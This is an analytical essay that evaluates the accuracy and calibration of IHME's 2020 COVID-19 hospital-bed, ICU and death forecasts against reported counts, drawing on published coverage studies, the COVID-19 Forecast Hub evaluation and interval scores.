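IHME's death forecasts for the same days were close. In a 2 April update, reprinted by Manchester Ink Link, IHME compared its first release with a week of reported deaths and judged its own New York forecast fairly accurate up to 1 April. The New York Times also found the death forecasts closer than the bed forecasts, in a story that Pulse Uganda republished as *Virus Deaths Mount, but New York Avoids Predicted Surge at Hospitals*.

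Accurate deaths up to 1 April do not quite prove that the hospital step was at fault, because many of the patients in bed that day would die later, if they died at all. The peak is a better test. This is how the first release did for New York:

| At New York's peak | Forecast of 26 March | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per day | 547 | close to 800 | 0.7 |
| Hospital beds | 48,311 | just under 19,000 | 2.5 |
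| Intensive care beds | 7,667 | about 4,900 | 1.6 |
| Ventilators | 4,141 | about 5,200 | 0.8 |

IHME predicted about a third too few deaths but two and a half times the actual number of beds. The step that converted deaths into beds must therefore have overstated the number of beds per death by a factor of about 3.7, an error that the low death forecast partly offset. With the right number of deaths, the same hospital parameters would have given a peak of about 71,000 beds.

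By 2 April IHME had raised its forecast of New York's peak from 547 deaths a day to 855, with an uncertainty interval of 524 to 1,090. The new death forecast was much closer to the actual peak, but the forecast of hospital beds had got worse. In its 1 April release, IHME forecast that more than 70,000 New Yorkers would be in hospital on 10 April, about four times the actual number.

The intervals narrowed at the same time. The upper end of the interval for New York's total deaths fell from 2.6 times the point forecast in the first release to 1.3 times by 2 April. An extra week of death reports justified some narrowing for deaths. It did not justify narrower intervals for beds, because death reports don't show how many patients there were for each death or how long they stayed.

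The interval in the first release may have nearly included the actual peak. RiverheadLOCAL reported an upper limit of 122,319 beds, 2.5 times the point forecast. If the lower limit was the same factor below the point forecast, it was about 19,100 beds, just above the actual peak. Nathaniel Hupert, a disease modeller at Weill Cornell Medicine, had estimated before mid-March that New York's peak would be between 13,800 and 61,000 patients, according to ProPublica. His range was proportionally narrower and comfortably included the actual peak, so the main problem with IHME's interval was that it was too high.

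The ventilator figures are less certain. The Washington Times (2020) reported the 5,200 figure on 16 April. It is slightly higher than the count of intensive care patients, so it may be an estimate. If it is about right, IHME forecast too many beds and too few ventilators for the same state in one release. IHME had assumed that 54% of intensive care patients would need a ventilator, and this low share offset much of the excess in patients.

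### Other states in early April

IHME revised its hospital parameters on 5 April, and its forecasts for New York soon improved. The 8 April release forecast about 21,000 COVID-19 patients in the state's hospitals on 10 April, 13% more than the actual count.

Other states did worse. The fullest list is in TheBlaze's *New and improved IHME models were supposed to accurately predict hospitalization*. TheBlaze is a conservative outlet and was looking for errors, but it took its counts from the COVID Tracking Project, and its New York figures agree well with those in the New York Times. It compared the 8 April release mostly with counts for the next day. Some of the states with current patient counts were these:

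| State | Forecast | Patients in hospital | Forecast ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 21,943 | 18,279 | 1.2 |
| New Jersey | 12,801 | 7,363 | 1.7 |
| Michigan | 5,781 | 3,826 | 1.5 |
| California (8 April) | 4,386 | 2,825 | 1.6 |
| Connecticut | 3,686 | 1,464 | 2.5 |
| Washington | 994 | 639 | 1.6 |
| Minnesota | 430 | 145 | 3.0 |
| North Dakota | 392 | 14 | 28 |

TheBlaze lists then-current counts for 18 states. Together these states had 37,327 patients, and the forecast of 56,544 was 51% too high. Without New York, the forecast was 82% too high. In the median state, it was 2.6 times the count.

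Because of these errors, IHME forecast bed shortages in New Jersey and Connecticut when both states had enough beds. By IHME's figures, New Jersey had 7,815 beds available and would need almost 5,000 more, but its patients still fitted into the beds it had. Connecticut had 1,738 beds available and was forecast to need more than twice that many, but its hospitals held 1,464 patients.

North Dakota's ratio is extreme but involves fewer than 400 beds. IHME had warned on 5 April that its forecasts for states with very few deaths would vary considerably between releases, according to the update in Manchester Ink Link.

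The count of 2,825 for California seems to include only confirmed COVID-19 patients. At about that time, the state's hospitals had roughly as many suspected patients as confirmed ones. If both groups were counted, the forecast would have been too low rather than too high.

The list also leaves out Delaware, Louisiana, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Virginia, five states with current counts where the forecast was about right or too low. Louisiana's patient count had already exceeded the upper end of its interval on 5 April. Still, the forecast predicted too many beds in 18 of 23 states.

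TheBlaze found that the count was outside the interval in at least four states, which it did not name. It had looked at 26 states, including the five omitted ones and three others that reported only cumulative totals. Coverage was therefore at most 85% for forecasts about a day ahead. If the intervals had been calibrated and the states independent, four or more misses would happen about 4% of the time. But many states shared the same pooled admissions-per-death ratio, so the misses are weaker evidence of miscalibration than they would be if the states were independent.

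TheBlaze described the counts as consistently near the bottom of IHME's ranges. If only about four states had counts outside their intervals, then in about half of the states the interval included the count even though the forecast was more than twice as high. Those intervals are very wide for a next-day forecast, because a state's occupancy can hardly change by more than a fifth in a day. They were wide because they reflected uncertainty about how many patients were already in hospital, which hospitals could have counted.

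### Cumulative totals set against occupancy

Some popular comparisons used cumulative hospitalizations instead of the number of patients in hospital. On 3 April, New York had 14,810 patients in hospital and 26,210 cumulative hospitalizations, so using the cumulative figure would have made IHME's forecast look much more accurate than it was.

TheBlaze marked three states in its list for which it had only cumulative totals. Florida had a forecast of 4,449 beds and 2,422 cumulative hospitalizations, Massachusetts 4,705 and 1,747, and Tennessee 957 and 505. Occupancy cannot exceed the cumulative total, so these pairs give a minimum for the error but not its exact size. If Florida's total was complete, its forecast was at least 84% too high. A cumulative total above the forecast would not show whether the forecast was too high or too low, because occupancy could be on either side of it.

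Nobody knew how many people were in hospital with COVID-19 nationally on 1 April. The College Fix's *University projections of COVID-19 hospitalizations turn out to be four times too* repeats a claim by Sean Davis, co-founder of the conservative site The Federalist, that IHME had forecast 121,000 hospitalizations for that date, about four times the actual number. When The Washington Times (2020) asked HHS for the actual number the next day, HHS had no data and referred the reporter to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which sent the reporter back to HHS. The newspaper then used the COVID Tracking Project's figure of 31,000 as the number of people in hospital that day.

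That figure was the sum of whatever counts the states published. Some states reported cumulative totals, which made it too high, and others were missing, which made it too low. We can't tell from the sum which effect was larger. Davis may have been right that the national forecast was far too high, but there is little evidence for his factor of four.

APM Reports (2020) wrote that the number of people in hospital in New York had grown by 80% in one day, from 3,805 on 25 March to 6,844 on 26 March. More likely, the first figure is for current patients and the second is for cumulative hospitalizations.

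### The national peak

IHME's estimates of peak national demand for hospital beds fell sharply during April. In late March, IHME expected the country to need nearly 225,000 beds at the peak, according to The Washington Times, and by 2 April it expected 262,092. The estimate was below 60,000 by mid-April and 68,884 in the 26 April preprint, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*.

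The CDC later estimated that about 84,000 COVID-19 patients were in American hospitals at the April peak, roughly a fifth of all inpatients. This is the best available figure, but it depends on the agency's adjustments for hospitals that did not report, and if it includes suspected cases, it is too high for confirmed ones. The table therefore gives the interval score, where lower is better, for two possible peaks: the CDC's 84,000 and 60,000, based on IHME's mid-April figure.

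| Release | Forecast peak beds | 95% interval | Score if the peak was 84,000 | Score if the peak was 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 262,092 | 123,885 to 417,672 | 1.89 million | 2.85 million |
| 5 April | 140,823 | 73,390 to about 285,000 | 0.21 million | 0.75 million |
| 26 April | 68,884 | 34,599 to 175,312 | 0.14 million | 0.14 million |

The 2 April interval missed the peak by a wide margin whichever figure is right. The 5 April interval included the CDC's figure but not a peak of 60,000, so whether it included the true peak depends on which figure is right. The 26 April estimate was 18% below the CDC's figure, and its interval included both figures.

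This last result is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because IHME placed the peak in mid-April, before the preprint appeared and at about the time its data ended. The interval was also very wide, with an upper end five times its lower end, for a number that hospitals were already reporting, though imperfectly.

Estimates of excess demand changed even more. The forecast shortage at the peak fell from 64,175 beds in the March preprint to 9,079 (interval 253 to 61,937) in the April one. This 86% fall overstates the change in forecast patients, because the shortage counts only patients beyond the number of free beds. If a state has 10,000 free beds and its forecast falls by a third, from 15,000 patients to 10,000, its shortage falls from 5,000 beds to zero.

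We also can't check IHME's forecast bed shortage against a count. IHME calculated it from licensed beds and average use in normal years, but hospitals cancelled operations, other patients stayed away, and managers found new space. According to ProPublica, Northwell Health, a chain of 17 hospitals in New York, went from 4,000 beds to 6,000 in two weeks and had about 5,500 patients at its busiest. Hospitals as a whole did not run out of beds, but this does not prove that the forecasts of patients were too high, and the patient counts are much better evidence.

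### IHME's explanations

Cuomo attributed the gap between forecast and actual patient numbers to New Yorkers mostly keeping to the restrictions, and Birx also credited the public. This may explain much of the error in some other models, which did not fully allow for distancing and had led the state to plan for as many as 140,000 beds. It does not explain IHME's error, because IHME had assumed distancing from the start. People also tend to need hospital care a week or more after infection, so a change in behaviour in the last days of March could hardly have reduced the number of patients by 1 April. And if distancing had worked much better than IHME expected, New York should have had fewer deaths than forecast, but it had more.

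IHME's main explanation was that it had overestimated admissions per death. Murray later told ProPublica that the ratio, 11.1 in March and 7.1 on 5 April, had fallen to about four. He thought doctors had at first admitted anyone they believed had COVID-19 and later only people who needed at least oxygen.

New York's figures support a low ratio of hospital admissions to deaths, and they show how much the delay between admission and death had inflated IHME's early estimate. By 1 April the state had 12,226 people in hospital, 6,142 discharged and 1,941 dead. Dividing total admissions by deaths gives a ratio of about 10, close to IHME's first estimate. But if 6,844 people had been admitted by 26 March, and patients who died did so six days after admission, as IHME assumed from 5 April, the ratio was about 3.5. This is rough, since not everyone died in hospital and an eight-day delay would give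 2.3. Still, it suggests that the true ratio in New York was already far below 11 in March, and that counting deaths too early inflated the first estimate at least as much as any later change in admissions.

The second explanation was shorter hospital stays. Ali Mokdad, a professor at the institute, suggested that sicker people might have come to hospital first. The new lengths of stay made little difference overall, because the figures for intensive care went up. Changing only the lengths of stay reduces the hospital care implied by each death from about 130 days to about 116. The main error was the ratio of admissions to deaths, because lowering that to four as well reduces the figure to 39 days, which is 3.4 times lower than at the start and nearly enough to account for the factor of 3.7 in New York.

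IHME also mentioned triage, which surely happened in New York but can explain only a small part of the gap on 1 April. For triage to explain the whole gap, hospitals would have had to turn away more than 38,000 people. On 10 April the emergency hospital in Manhattan's Javits Center had about 2,500 beds and 300 patients. Triage also can't explain why forecasts were too high in states whose hospitals had plenty of room.

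By the end of April IHME was using more hospital data. The April preprint describes how it used recent admissions to predict deaths over the next eight days, added these predictions to the data for the death curve, and then calculated bed use from the deaths. The number of patients in hospital could now influence the bed forecast, but only through the predicted deaths.

### When a revision shows that an interval was too narrow

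IHME was right to revise its forecast as new data arrived, replacing a ratio based on 46 deaths with one based on 2,908, and the forecast for New York was much better afterwards. Whether the earlier intervals were wide enough to allow for such a change is a separate question.

If the intervals are well calibrated, forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If they can predict that it will be downwards, the current forecast is already too high. Mokdad told the New York Times that IHME had continually revised its bed forecasts downwards, although the forecast had risen between late March and 2 April. A few falls in a row can be due to chance, but a long run of them is a sign of bias.

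The second condition concerns width. Uncertainty about the peak on 2 April had to cover both the revisions still to come and the uncertainty that would remain after them. In terms of variance,

variance now = expected variance later + variance of the revision.

Uncertainty about a fixed number, such as the peak of the first wave, should shrink on average as data come in, but IHME's grew. The upper end of its interval for peak beds was 3.4 times the lower end on 2 April, 3.9 times on 5 April and 5.1 times on 26 April, after the peak had passed. New data can occasionally make a forecaster less certain, and the change on 5 April came partly from a new method of calculating intervals. But IHME called that method more rigorous, and if its intervals were still this wide with more data, the earlier ones should have been wider still.

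The sizes of the revisions support the same conclusion. IHME's final estimate of 68,884 beds was below the lower end of both earlier intervals, though only just below that of 5 April. These two misses share a cause, so they should not count as independent failures. The revisions of total US deaths, by contrast, look like ordinary updating. IHME's point forecast went from 81,114 to 93,531, then to 81,766 and 60,308, and each new forecast was within all the earlier intervals.

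The first interval for excess demand passes the same test, since 9,079 is slightly above its lower end of 7,977. It passes because it was very wide, and because a shortage can shrink almost to zero without demand itself falling that far.

The revision of 5 April counts against the earlier interval because IHME could have worked out in March how much a larger sample might change the bed forecast. A large revision would not count against an interval if it reflected a broken assumption, such as a state reopening early.

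## Coverage tests of the death forecasts

The first formal test of IHME's intervals examined deaths, not hospital beds. But the bed intervals were little more than rescaled death intervals, so if the death intervals were too narrow, the bed intervals were too.

Not every error in the death forecasts has much effect on the bed forecasts, though. The number of patients in hospital is related to deaths over a week or more, so irregularities in daily reporting largely average out. If daily reports scatter independently by 20% around their expected value, a ten-day average scatters by only about 6%. When a state reports Sunday's deaths on Tuesday, its counts may fall outside the daily interval on both days with little effect on the bed forecast. But if the whole forecast death curve is too high or too low, the bed forecast will be wrong as well.

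### Coverage across the states

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, treated the IHME model as a black box and checked only its results. For each state, they compared Johns Hopkins University's count of daily deaths with the 95% interval that IHME had given for that day. They then calculated the share of states whose count fell inside. IHME did not publish new forecasts every day, so one-day-ahead coverage is available for eleven days:

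| Day | Inside the interval | Count below it | Count above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| Tuesday 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| Wednesday 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Thursday 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Saturday 4 April | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Wednesday 8 April | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Monday 13 April | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Friday 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuesday 28 April | 94% | 6% | 0% |
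| Wednesday 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Saturday 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

For the first releases, the intervals covered between 24% and 49% of the counts, when they should have covered about 95%. (The share of counts outside the intervals is 49% to 73% in the paper's discussion, but 51% to 76% in its table.) Over the four days, about a third of the counts were inside the intervals, a third below and a third above. If the errors were normally distributed around the forecasts, the intervals needed to be about 4.6 times as wide to cover 95% of the counts.

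Coverage rose to between 74% and 100% in April, after IHME began to base its intervals on past forecast errors. It then fell to 45% with the early May revision, which added a transmission model. IHME published that revision on 4 May, so Marchant and colleagues presumably counted "one day ahead" from the last day of data rather than from publication.

Marchant and colleagues examined whether coverage had improved because the forecasts were better or because the intervals were wider. For each state, they divided the interval's width on the day of the forecast peak by the number of deaths forecast for that day. This relative width increased sharply with the April releases (p < 0.001) and shrank again in May, though they show the widths only in a chart. The point forecasts had not improved. Percentage errors one day ahead were larger on 4 and 13 April than on the other days, and errors four days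 ahead did not clearly differ between releases (p = 0.40).

The two mid-April releases had an average coverage of 95% over horizons of one to four days, which is what 95% intervals should have. Marchant and colleagues concluded that the April intervals might be too wide to be useful for policy, but they did not look for narrower intervals with the same coverage, which would be needed to show that these were too wide. The 100% coverage on 17 April is also weak evidence, since about fifty independent, calibrated 95% intervals would all contain the observed value 7% or 8% of the time.

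Differences in the day of the week also complicate the comparison of point forecasts. The first releases were tested against counts from a Monday to a Thursday, while the two April days with larger errors were a Saturday and Easter Monday, when deaths were probably reported less regularly. The April point forecasts therefore seem no better than the first ones, but there is little reason to think they were worse.

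Marchant and colleagues also found that an extra day of data hardly helped. For the 25 locations where deaths on 31 March were above the interval, they compared the errors of forecasts made one day and two days before. The two sets of errors were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 96%). But the errors would be similar even if the model was using the new data properly, because both forecasts were compared with the same reported count and a good forecast should not usually change much in a day.

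### New York and three other models

Chin, Samia and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the earlier study, followed a single state for longer in *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020). They compared New York's daily deaths from 25 March to 5 June with forecasts up to 14 days ahead from the IHME model and three others that published 95% intervals or something close to them. They judged each model mainly against the death count its developers had used.

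For IHME's March forecasts, 45.7% of the daily death counts were outside the 95% intervals, compared with the expected 5% or so. For forecasts made between 3 April and 3 May, 26.0% were outside, even though the intervals were by then roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths wide in a state where deaths peaked at close to 800 a day. After the revision of 4 May, the intervals narrowed sharply, and 47.4% of the counts were outside.

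The other models were overconfident too:

| Model | First forecast | Share of New York's daily counts outside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | 25 March | 45.7% in March, 26.0% from 3 April to 3 May, 47.4% after that |
| Youyang Gu, an independent modeller | 2 April | 31.1% overall |
| University of Texas at Austin | 14 April | 14.6% one day ahead, 67.5% fourteen days ahead |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 16 April | 40.0% one day ahead, 9.1% fourteen days ahead |

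The Los Alamos model's intervals came closest to 95% coverage at horizons of five days or more. But its forecasts began only on 16 April, too late for the decisions New York had to make in March, and the four models were not all tested on the same weeks. The coverage of Gu's intervals improved over time. Before May, almost half of the counts fell outside them at both one and fourteen days ahead. From 1 May onwards, 28.6% fell outside at one day ahead and 13.6% at fourteen. None of the four models was clearly best at point forecasts. Across all of them, only 10.2% of forecasts came within 10% of the reported number of deaths.

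IHME's April coverage in New York was at the bottom of the range that Marchant and colleagues found across the country. One likely reason is that the forecast horizons differ. Another is that death counts are easier to cover in states with few deaths. If a state reports no deaths or one death on most days, an interval from zero to three will nearly always contain the reported number.

A commenter on *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* (2020), a post about the Marchant study on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, similarly noted that a forecaster could reach 96% coverage with intervals from zero to infinity for 48 states and absurd forecasts for the other two. IHME's April intervals were far less extreme, but they may well have been wider than necessary in states with few deaths and too narrow in New York, where hospitals most needed the forecasts.

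### Why coverage was worse one day ahead

Chin and colleagues found that the intervals from IHME's March and May models contained more of New York's death counts seven days ahead than one day ahead, although one might expect nearer forecasts to be more reliable. National coverage followed a similar pattern, at least for March and April. Averaged over the releases that Marchant and colleagues tested, the first model's coverage was 33% one day ahead and about 40% two to four days ahead. For the April releases, it rose from 88% one day ahead to 91% four days ahead.

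This may be because intervals usually widen with the horizon but the scatter in daily reports does not. Suppose reported deaths scatter around their expected value with a standard deviation of 20, and a forecaster's interval reflects only uncertainty about the expected value. That uncertainty has a standard deviation of 5 for tomorrow and 25 for a week from now.

| Horizon | Standard deviation in the interval | Standard deviation of the actual error | Coverage |
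|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | √(5² + 20²) ≈ 20.6 | 37% |
| 7 days | 25 | √(25² + 20²) ≈ 32.0 | 87% |

The forecast for next week is less accurate, but its interval has much better coverage because the scatter it omits is a smaller part of the total error. Los Alamos's intervals also missed less often at longer horizons, perhaps for the same reason. The Texas model's forecasts tended to be too low, and its misses increased from 14.6% to 67.5% as the horizon lengthened because the errors in its curve grew faster than its intervals.

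The University of Sydney's *US COVID-19 deaths "poorly predicted" by IHME model* (2020), a press statement about the Marchant study, quotes co-author Martin Tanner as worried about IHME's long-term predictions if it had difficulty predicting the next day's deaths. Next-day misses are weak evidence for this reasonable worry, because they depend heavily on reporting, which matters less for the total over a month. Long-term forecasts can go wrong for different reasons, such as a curve that falls too steeply after its peak.

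### Objections to the daily tests

Several readers of Gelman's blog thought that Marchant and colleagues had been too hard on IHME. One argued that the intervals were meant to cover only the smooth curve underlying the daily counts. That fits *Appendix B*, where the simulated forecasts are samples of the mean curve.

This is probably the main reason coverage was so low in March. Another reader reported finding an interval of 129 to 131 deaths in IHME's data. If that was a forecast, and not a day for which IHME already had the count, the interval cannot have been for the reported number. Even if deaths occurred independently and all were reported on time, the count would fall between 129 and 131 only about 10% of the time.

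The objection explains the misses but does not fully excuse them. IHME published the intervals around forecasts of daily deaths, and most readers would have expected the next day's count to fall inside them. In April, Live Free or Dichotomize said that leaving several kinds of uncertainty out of the intervals was neither unusual nor bad, and warned that including all of them might leave "basically no answers". That may be true, but planners need to know if intervals that include all the uncertainty are too wide to be useful.

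Irregular reporting also makes bias hard to judge. Marchant and colleagues concluded that the May model systematically overestimated deaths. The reported count fell below the interval in 47% of states on Saturday 2 May, 59% on Sunday and 71% on Monday, but only 25% on Tuesday. This looks like the weekly reporting cycle that Murray had complained about, so the apparent bias may be mostly a weekend effect. The intervals were still too narrow, because even on Tuesday, when misses were almost evenly split between high and low, coverage was only 55%.

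Irregular death reporting alone can't explain the differences in coverage, because releases tested against the same day's reports also differed widely. On 5 April, intervals from the last of the initial releases contained the reported deaths in 33% of states, and those from the next release did so in 84%. On 2 May, a late April release covered 88% of states four days ahead, while the new model covered 45% one day ahead. IHME had replaced its late April intervals, which roughly allowed for the noise in reporting, with intervals that did not.

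Death counts also differed between sources. Chin and colleagues plotted five for New York and found that they differed substantially from day to day. One Johns Hopkins series had a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a correction. IHME used the New York Times count, according to Chin and colleagues, but Marchant and colleagues compared its forecasts with the Johns Hopkins count, which probably added some misses. Still, IHME's coverage was too low on all three of the counts that Chin and colleagues used to test the models.

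From 7 May the New York Times count included probable as well as confirmed deaths, which produced a spike that no model could have predicted. The spike affects only one day out of about a month, so it can't account for the 47.4% of counts that fell outside IHME's intervals after 4 May. The wider definition may explain somewhat more if it also raised the daily numbers from then on.

The binomial test in the Marchant study is also less decisive than it looks, because it treats the states as independent and they were not. On 30 March far more states had counts below their intervals than above, and on 31 March far more had counts above than below. Marchant and colleagues calculated that any coverage below 88% was significantly lower than 95%, so the intervals failed the test on 4, 8 and 13 April and passed on the other three April days.

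If the misses in any two states have a correlation of even 0.1, fifty states provide only as much information as eight or nine independent ones, and the standard error of the coverage figure rises from about 3 percentage points to 7.5. A result of 84% could then easily be due to chance. The 74% on 4 April would still look too low, and the results for March would be far too low under any plausible correlation. The New York results are not independent either, because Chin and colleagues compared each day's count with up to fourteen forecasts of it.

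### Weekly and longer totals

Totals over longer periods are a better guide to the death curve, since daily irregularities mostly cancel. An early hint came from another reader of Gelman's blog, who compared IHME's forecasts for ten European countries using data up to 5, 9 and 12 April. For two of the countries, the intervals for deaths by the end of May did not overlap from one week to the next, so at least one interval in each pair had to miss the final number. Within days, deaths in Italy, France and Belgium had passed the original forecast for the end of May.

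The most thorough test of the intervals comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that collected forecasts from more than 90 research groups in partnership with the CDC. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) tests both the point forecasts and the intervals of 28 models, using forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The models include an ensemble (a combination of the submitted forecasts) and a simple baseline. The baseline's point forecast was the previous week's number of deaths, and its intervals were based on past week-to-week changes.

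IHME submitted 11,116 forecasts for the 50 states. Its results compare with those of the baseline and the ensemble as follows:

| | IHME | Baseline | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 59% | 88% | 90% |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 25% | 51% | 53% |
| Error of point forecasts, relative to the baseline | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Weighted interval score, relative to the baseline | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

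IHME's coverage of 59% was the sixth lowest of the 28 models, and the typical model reached about 79%. If IHME's errors were normally distributed around its forecasts, its 95% intervals would have needed to be about 2.4 times as wide and its 50% intervals about 2.1 times as wide. These estimates are fairly close, which suggests that IHME understated its uncertainty throughout the range and was not just missing in a few extreme weeks.

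This is much stronger evidence than the daily tests because it covers 18 months and several waves, and weekly totals remove the Monday dips. States still revised their counts or reported a backlog of deaths in a single week, and errors were correlated between states and between weeks. But every model faced these problems, and several had coverage above 85%.

The Forecast Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but Cramer and colleagues note that most models depended on assumptions about policy and behaviour. These assumptions may explain some of IHME's misses, but they hardly justify such narrow intervals.

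IHME's weighted interval score was still 21% better than the baseline's and ranked twelfth among the 28 models. Its better point forecasts and narrower intervals outweighed the penalties for its many misses. On average, a planner would have done better using IHME's forecasts than assuming that next month would be like last week, but the 95% intervals missed too often to be taken literally.

In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) reached a harsher verdict using a different method, Cooke's classical model, which is a technique for assessing human experts. They tested the point forecasts and uncertainty of 22 individual models, using weekly deaths four weeks ahead in 49 states during 2021. Each forecast divides the possible outcomes into six ranges, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the actual numbers.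 The calibration score is the probability that calibrated forecasts would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. They multiplied this by an information score, which is higher for narrower forecasts.

Colonna and colleagues identify the models only by letter in their results, but IHME is almost certainly Model K. IHME is eleventh in their alphabetical list of models, and K is the eleventh letter, just as the baseline is third and is labeled C. They also write that the media mentioned Model K far more than any other model. Model K was one of the four best models for point forecasts but had the third-worst combined score for uncertainty. Again this was a common fault, as only 6 of the 22 models had a median calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

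The method wrongly assumes that the weeks are independent, which makes calibration scores too low for every model. Forecasts made four weeks ahead in successive weeks will miss the same turning point. Colonna and colleagues also left out 18 weeks of the year entirely because they used only weeks and states for which all the models had forecasts.

The baseline did better than nearly all individual models in the Delft study but worse than most in the Forecast Hub evaluation. Much of this difference comes from how the two studies scored forecasts. In Cooke's method, a near miss counts as much as a large one, and a poorly calibrated model scores badly however accurate its point forecasts are. The weighted interval score penalizes larger misses more, so a model with accurate point forecasts can do well even if its intervals are too narrow. The results for IHME were largely the same in both studies.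 Its point forecasts were better than most, and its intervals were much too narrow.

Neither study tested hospital forecasts. Cramer and colleagues think that deaths may be easier to predict than hospitalizations because they come later in an epidemic. If IHME still derived its bed intervals from deaths, as it had in April 2020, the bed intervals' coverage was probably lower than 59%.

### Point accuracy in IHME's own evaluation

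Friedman and colleagues, IHME's own forecasters, compared seven international models. They tested only point forecasts, although some of the models, including IHME's, published intervals. They measured errors in cumulative deaths and in the date of the peak. For forecasts released in October 2020, IHME's median absolute error was 9.4% six weeks ahead and 24.6% twelve weeks ahead. Only a model from the University of Southern California had lower errors worldwide, at 6.9% and 23.7%. In a comparison of the most recent forecasts available, IHME had the lowest twelve-week error, at 23.6%.

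Friedman and colleagues were evaluating their own model, which is a reason for caution, but they published their code and data, and their result is consistent with the two independent studies. Their use of cumulative deaths is a larger concern because it makes the errors look small. If a country has had 100,000 deaths and another 10,000 people die over the next six weeks, a forecast of no further deaths would be only 9% too low. Friedman and colleagues also shifted every forecast to match the reported total on its release date, which removes any error in the starting point. This is fair for comparing models that used different data, but it makes all of them look somewhat more accurate than the forecasts the public saw.

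Across the models, the median error in the date of peak deaths was 8 days for forecasts made one week before the peak and 29 days for those made eight weeks before. The models tended to place peaks about a week too early. An error of several weeks in the peak's date may matter more to a hospital than a moderate error in total deaths, because the hospital needs beds and nurses on particular days.

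Friedman and colleagues suggest that hospital administrators might plan for the higher end of the forecast range. This is sensible if the upper limit is high enough. They did not test whether it was, and the Forecast Hub results suggest deaths exceeded IHME's upper limits much more often than they should have.

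## A coverage test of intensive care beds in New York

The only published test of IHME's hospital intervals against patient counts seems to be in the New York study by Chin and colleagues, which also found too many misses in the death forecasts. For each IHME release from 25 March to 5 June 2020, they plotted the forecast number of occupied intensive care beds and its 95% interval against the number of COVID-19 patients actually in intensive care. They could not compare IHME with other models because no other group was publishing early daily forecasts of this kind for the state.

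IHME later estimated that New York State had only 718 intensive care beds free at the start of the epidemic, which left little room for error.

### The forecasts for 1 April

The releases of 25 to 31 March all gave an interval for 1 April, and none included the actual number. The intervals were roughly 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, but the forecasts were far too high. (Chin and colleagues date IHME's first release to 25 March, a day before it was published.)

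If 3,022 patients were in intensive care that day, as The Western Journal reported, the lower end of every interval was above 3,022. Given the intervals' widths, the narrowest must then have extended beyond 8,000 beds and the widest beyond 18,000.

A wide interval was easier to justify on 25 March than on 31 March. Suppose a forecaster knew only that the number of patients would grow by between 5% and 30% a day. Over a week, the number would grow by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.3, so the upper end of the interval should be more than four times the lower end. Over a single day, the upper end should be only about 24% above the lower end.

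Actual growth was about 10% a day. Governor Cuomo reported 4,000 intensive care patients on 4 April, up from about 3,000 three days earlier, according to Rev's *Andrew Cuomo COVID-19 Briefing Transcript April 4* (2020). That is an increase of around 300 a day, yet IHME's next-day interval, which was at least 5,000 beds wide, did not contain the actual number.

These misses provide little more evidence than a single miss would, because all the releases forecast the same day and used the same hospital parameters, which IHME replaced on 5 April.

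### Too wide and too narrow

The interval score shows how costly such a misplaced interval is. The intervals in this table are invented, and the outcome is 3,000 patients:

| Invented interval | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 15,000 | 10,000 | 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 to 15,000 | 14,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| 2,750 to 3,575 | 825 | 0 | 825 |

Lowering the bottom of the interval from 5,000 to 1,000 adds 4,000 points for width but removes the 80,000-point penalty. A forecaster who could not rule out 3,000 patients should therefore have published the wider interval.

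The last interval is one a forecaster might have published by starting from the previous day's number of patients. Daily growth of 10% gives a forecast of about 2,750 patients for 31 March, and growth of zero and 30% gives the lower and upper ends of the interval. This method requires the previous day's count, which hospitals had.

IHME's late March intervals were too narrow to reflect the uncertainty of inferring patient numbers from deaths, even though they were already too wide for a next-day forecast. Wider intervals would have reflected that uncertainty better, but using hospital counts would have made the forecasts much more useful.

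Even a fairly wide uncertainty interval might have missed the actual number of intensive care beds. IHME forecast 10,050 for 1 April, so the interval's lower end had to be below 30% of the forecast to include the actual number. The factor of 2.9 calculated earlier for all beds would have put the lower end at about 3,500, still slightly too high. Uncertainty about the share of patients who needed intensive care might have widened the interval just enough.

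### Zero patients by mid-May

From the third week of April to early June, IHME's point forecasts were too low. In late April, IHME forecast that New York would have no intensive care beds in use by mid-May, but it still had patients in intensive care then.

One likely reason is that the death curve falls steeply after its peak. The simulation of hospital stays probably made the problem worse. According to *Approximate Bayesian Computation for an Explicit-Duration Hidden Markov Model* (2021), which presents another hospital model, IHME's simulated survivors entered hospital on the same day as the patient who died, six days before the death, and those who needed intensive care spent the middle 13 days of a 20-day stay in the unit. They therefore left intensive care ten or eleven days after the death, so the simulated units emptied soon after the forecast deaths stopped.

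Intensive care units empty more slowly than a fixed length of stay would imply, because some patients stay much longer than average. If stays had a mean of 13 days but followed an exponential distribution, about 7% of patients would still be there after 35 days, roughly the time from New York's April peak to mid-May, compared with none if every stay lasted exactly 13 days.

Chin and colleagues do not report how many of the April and May intervals missed. But in late April IHME's intervals were still proportional to its forecasts, so its near-zero forecasts for mid-May would have had upper ends close to zero too. If 500 patients remained, a hypothetical interval of 0 to 20 beds would score 19,220, with 19,200 of those points coming from the miss. Such an interval is overconfident because it is too narrow, unlike the March intervals, which were wide but misplaced.

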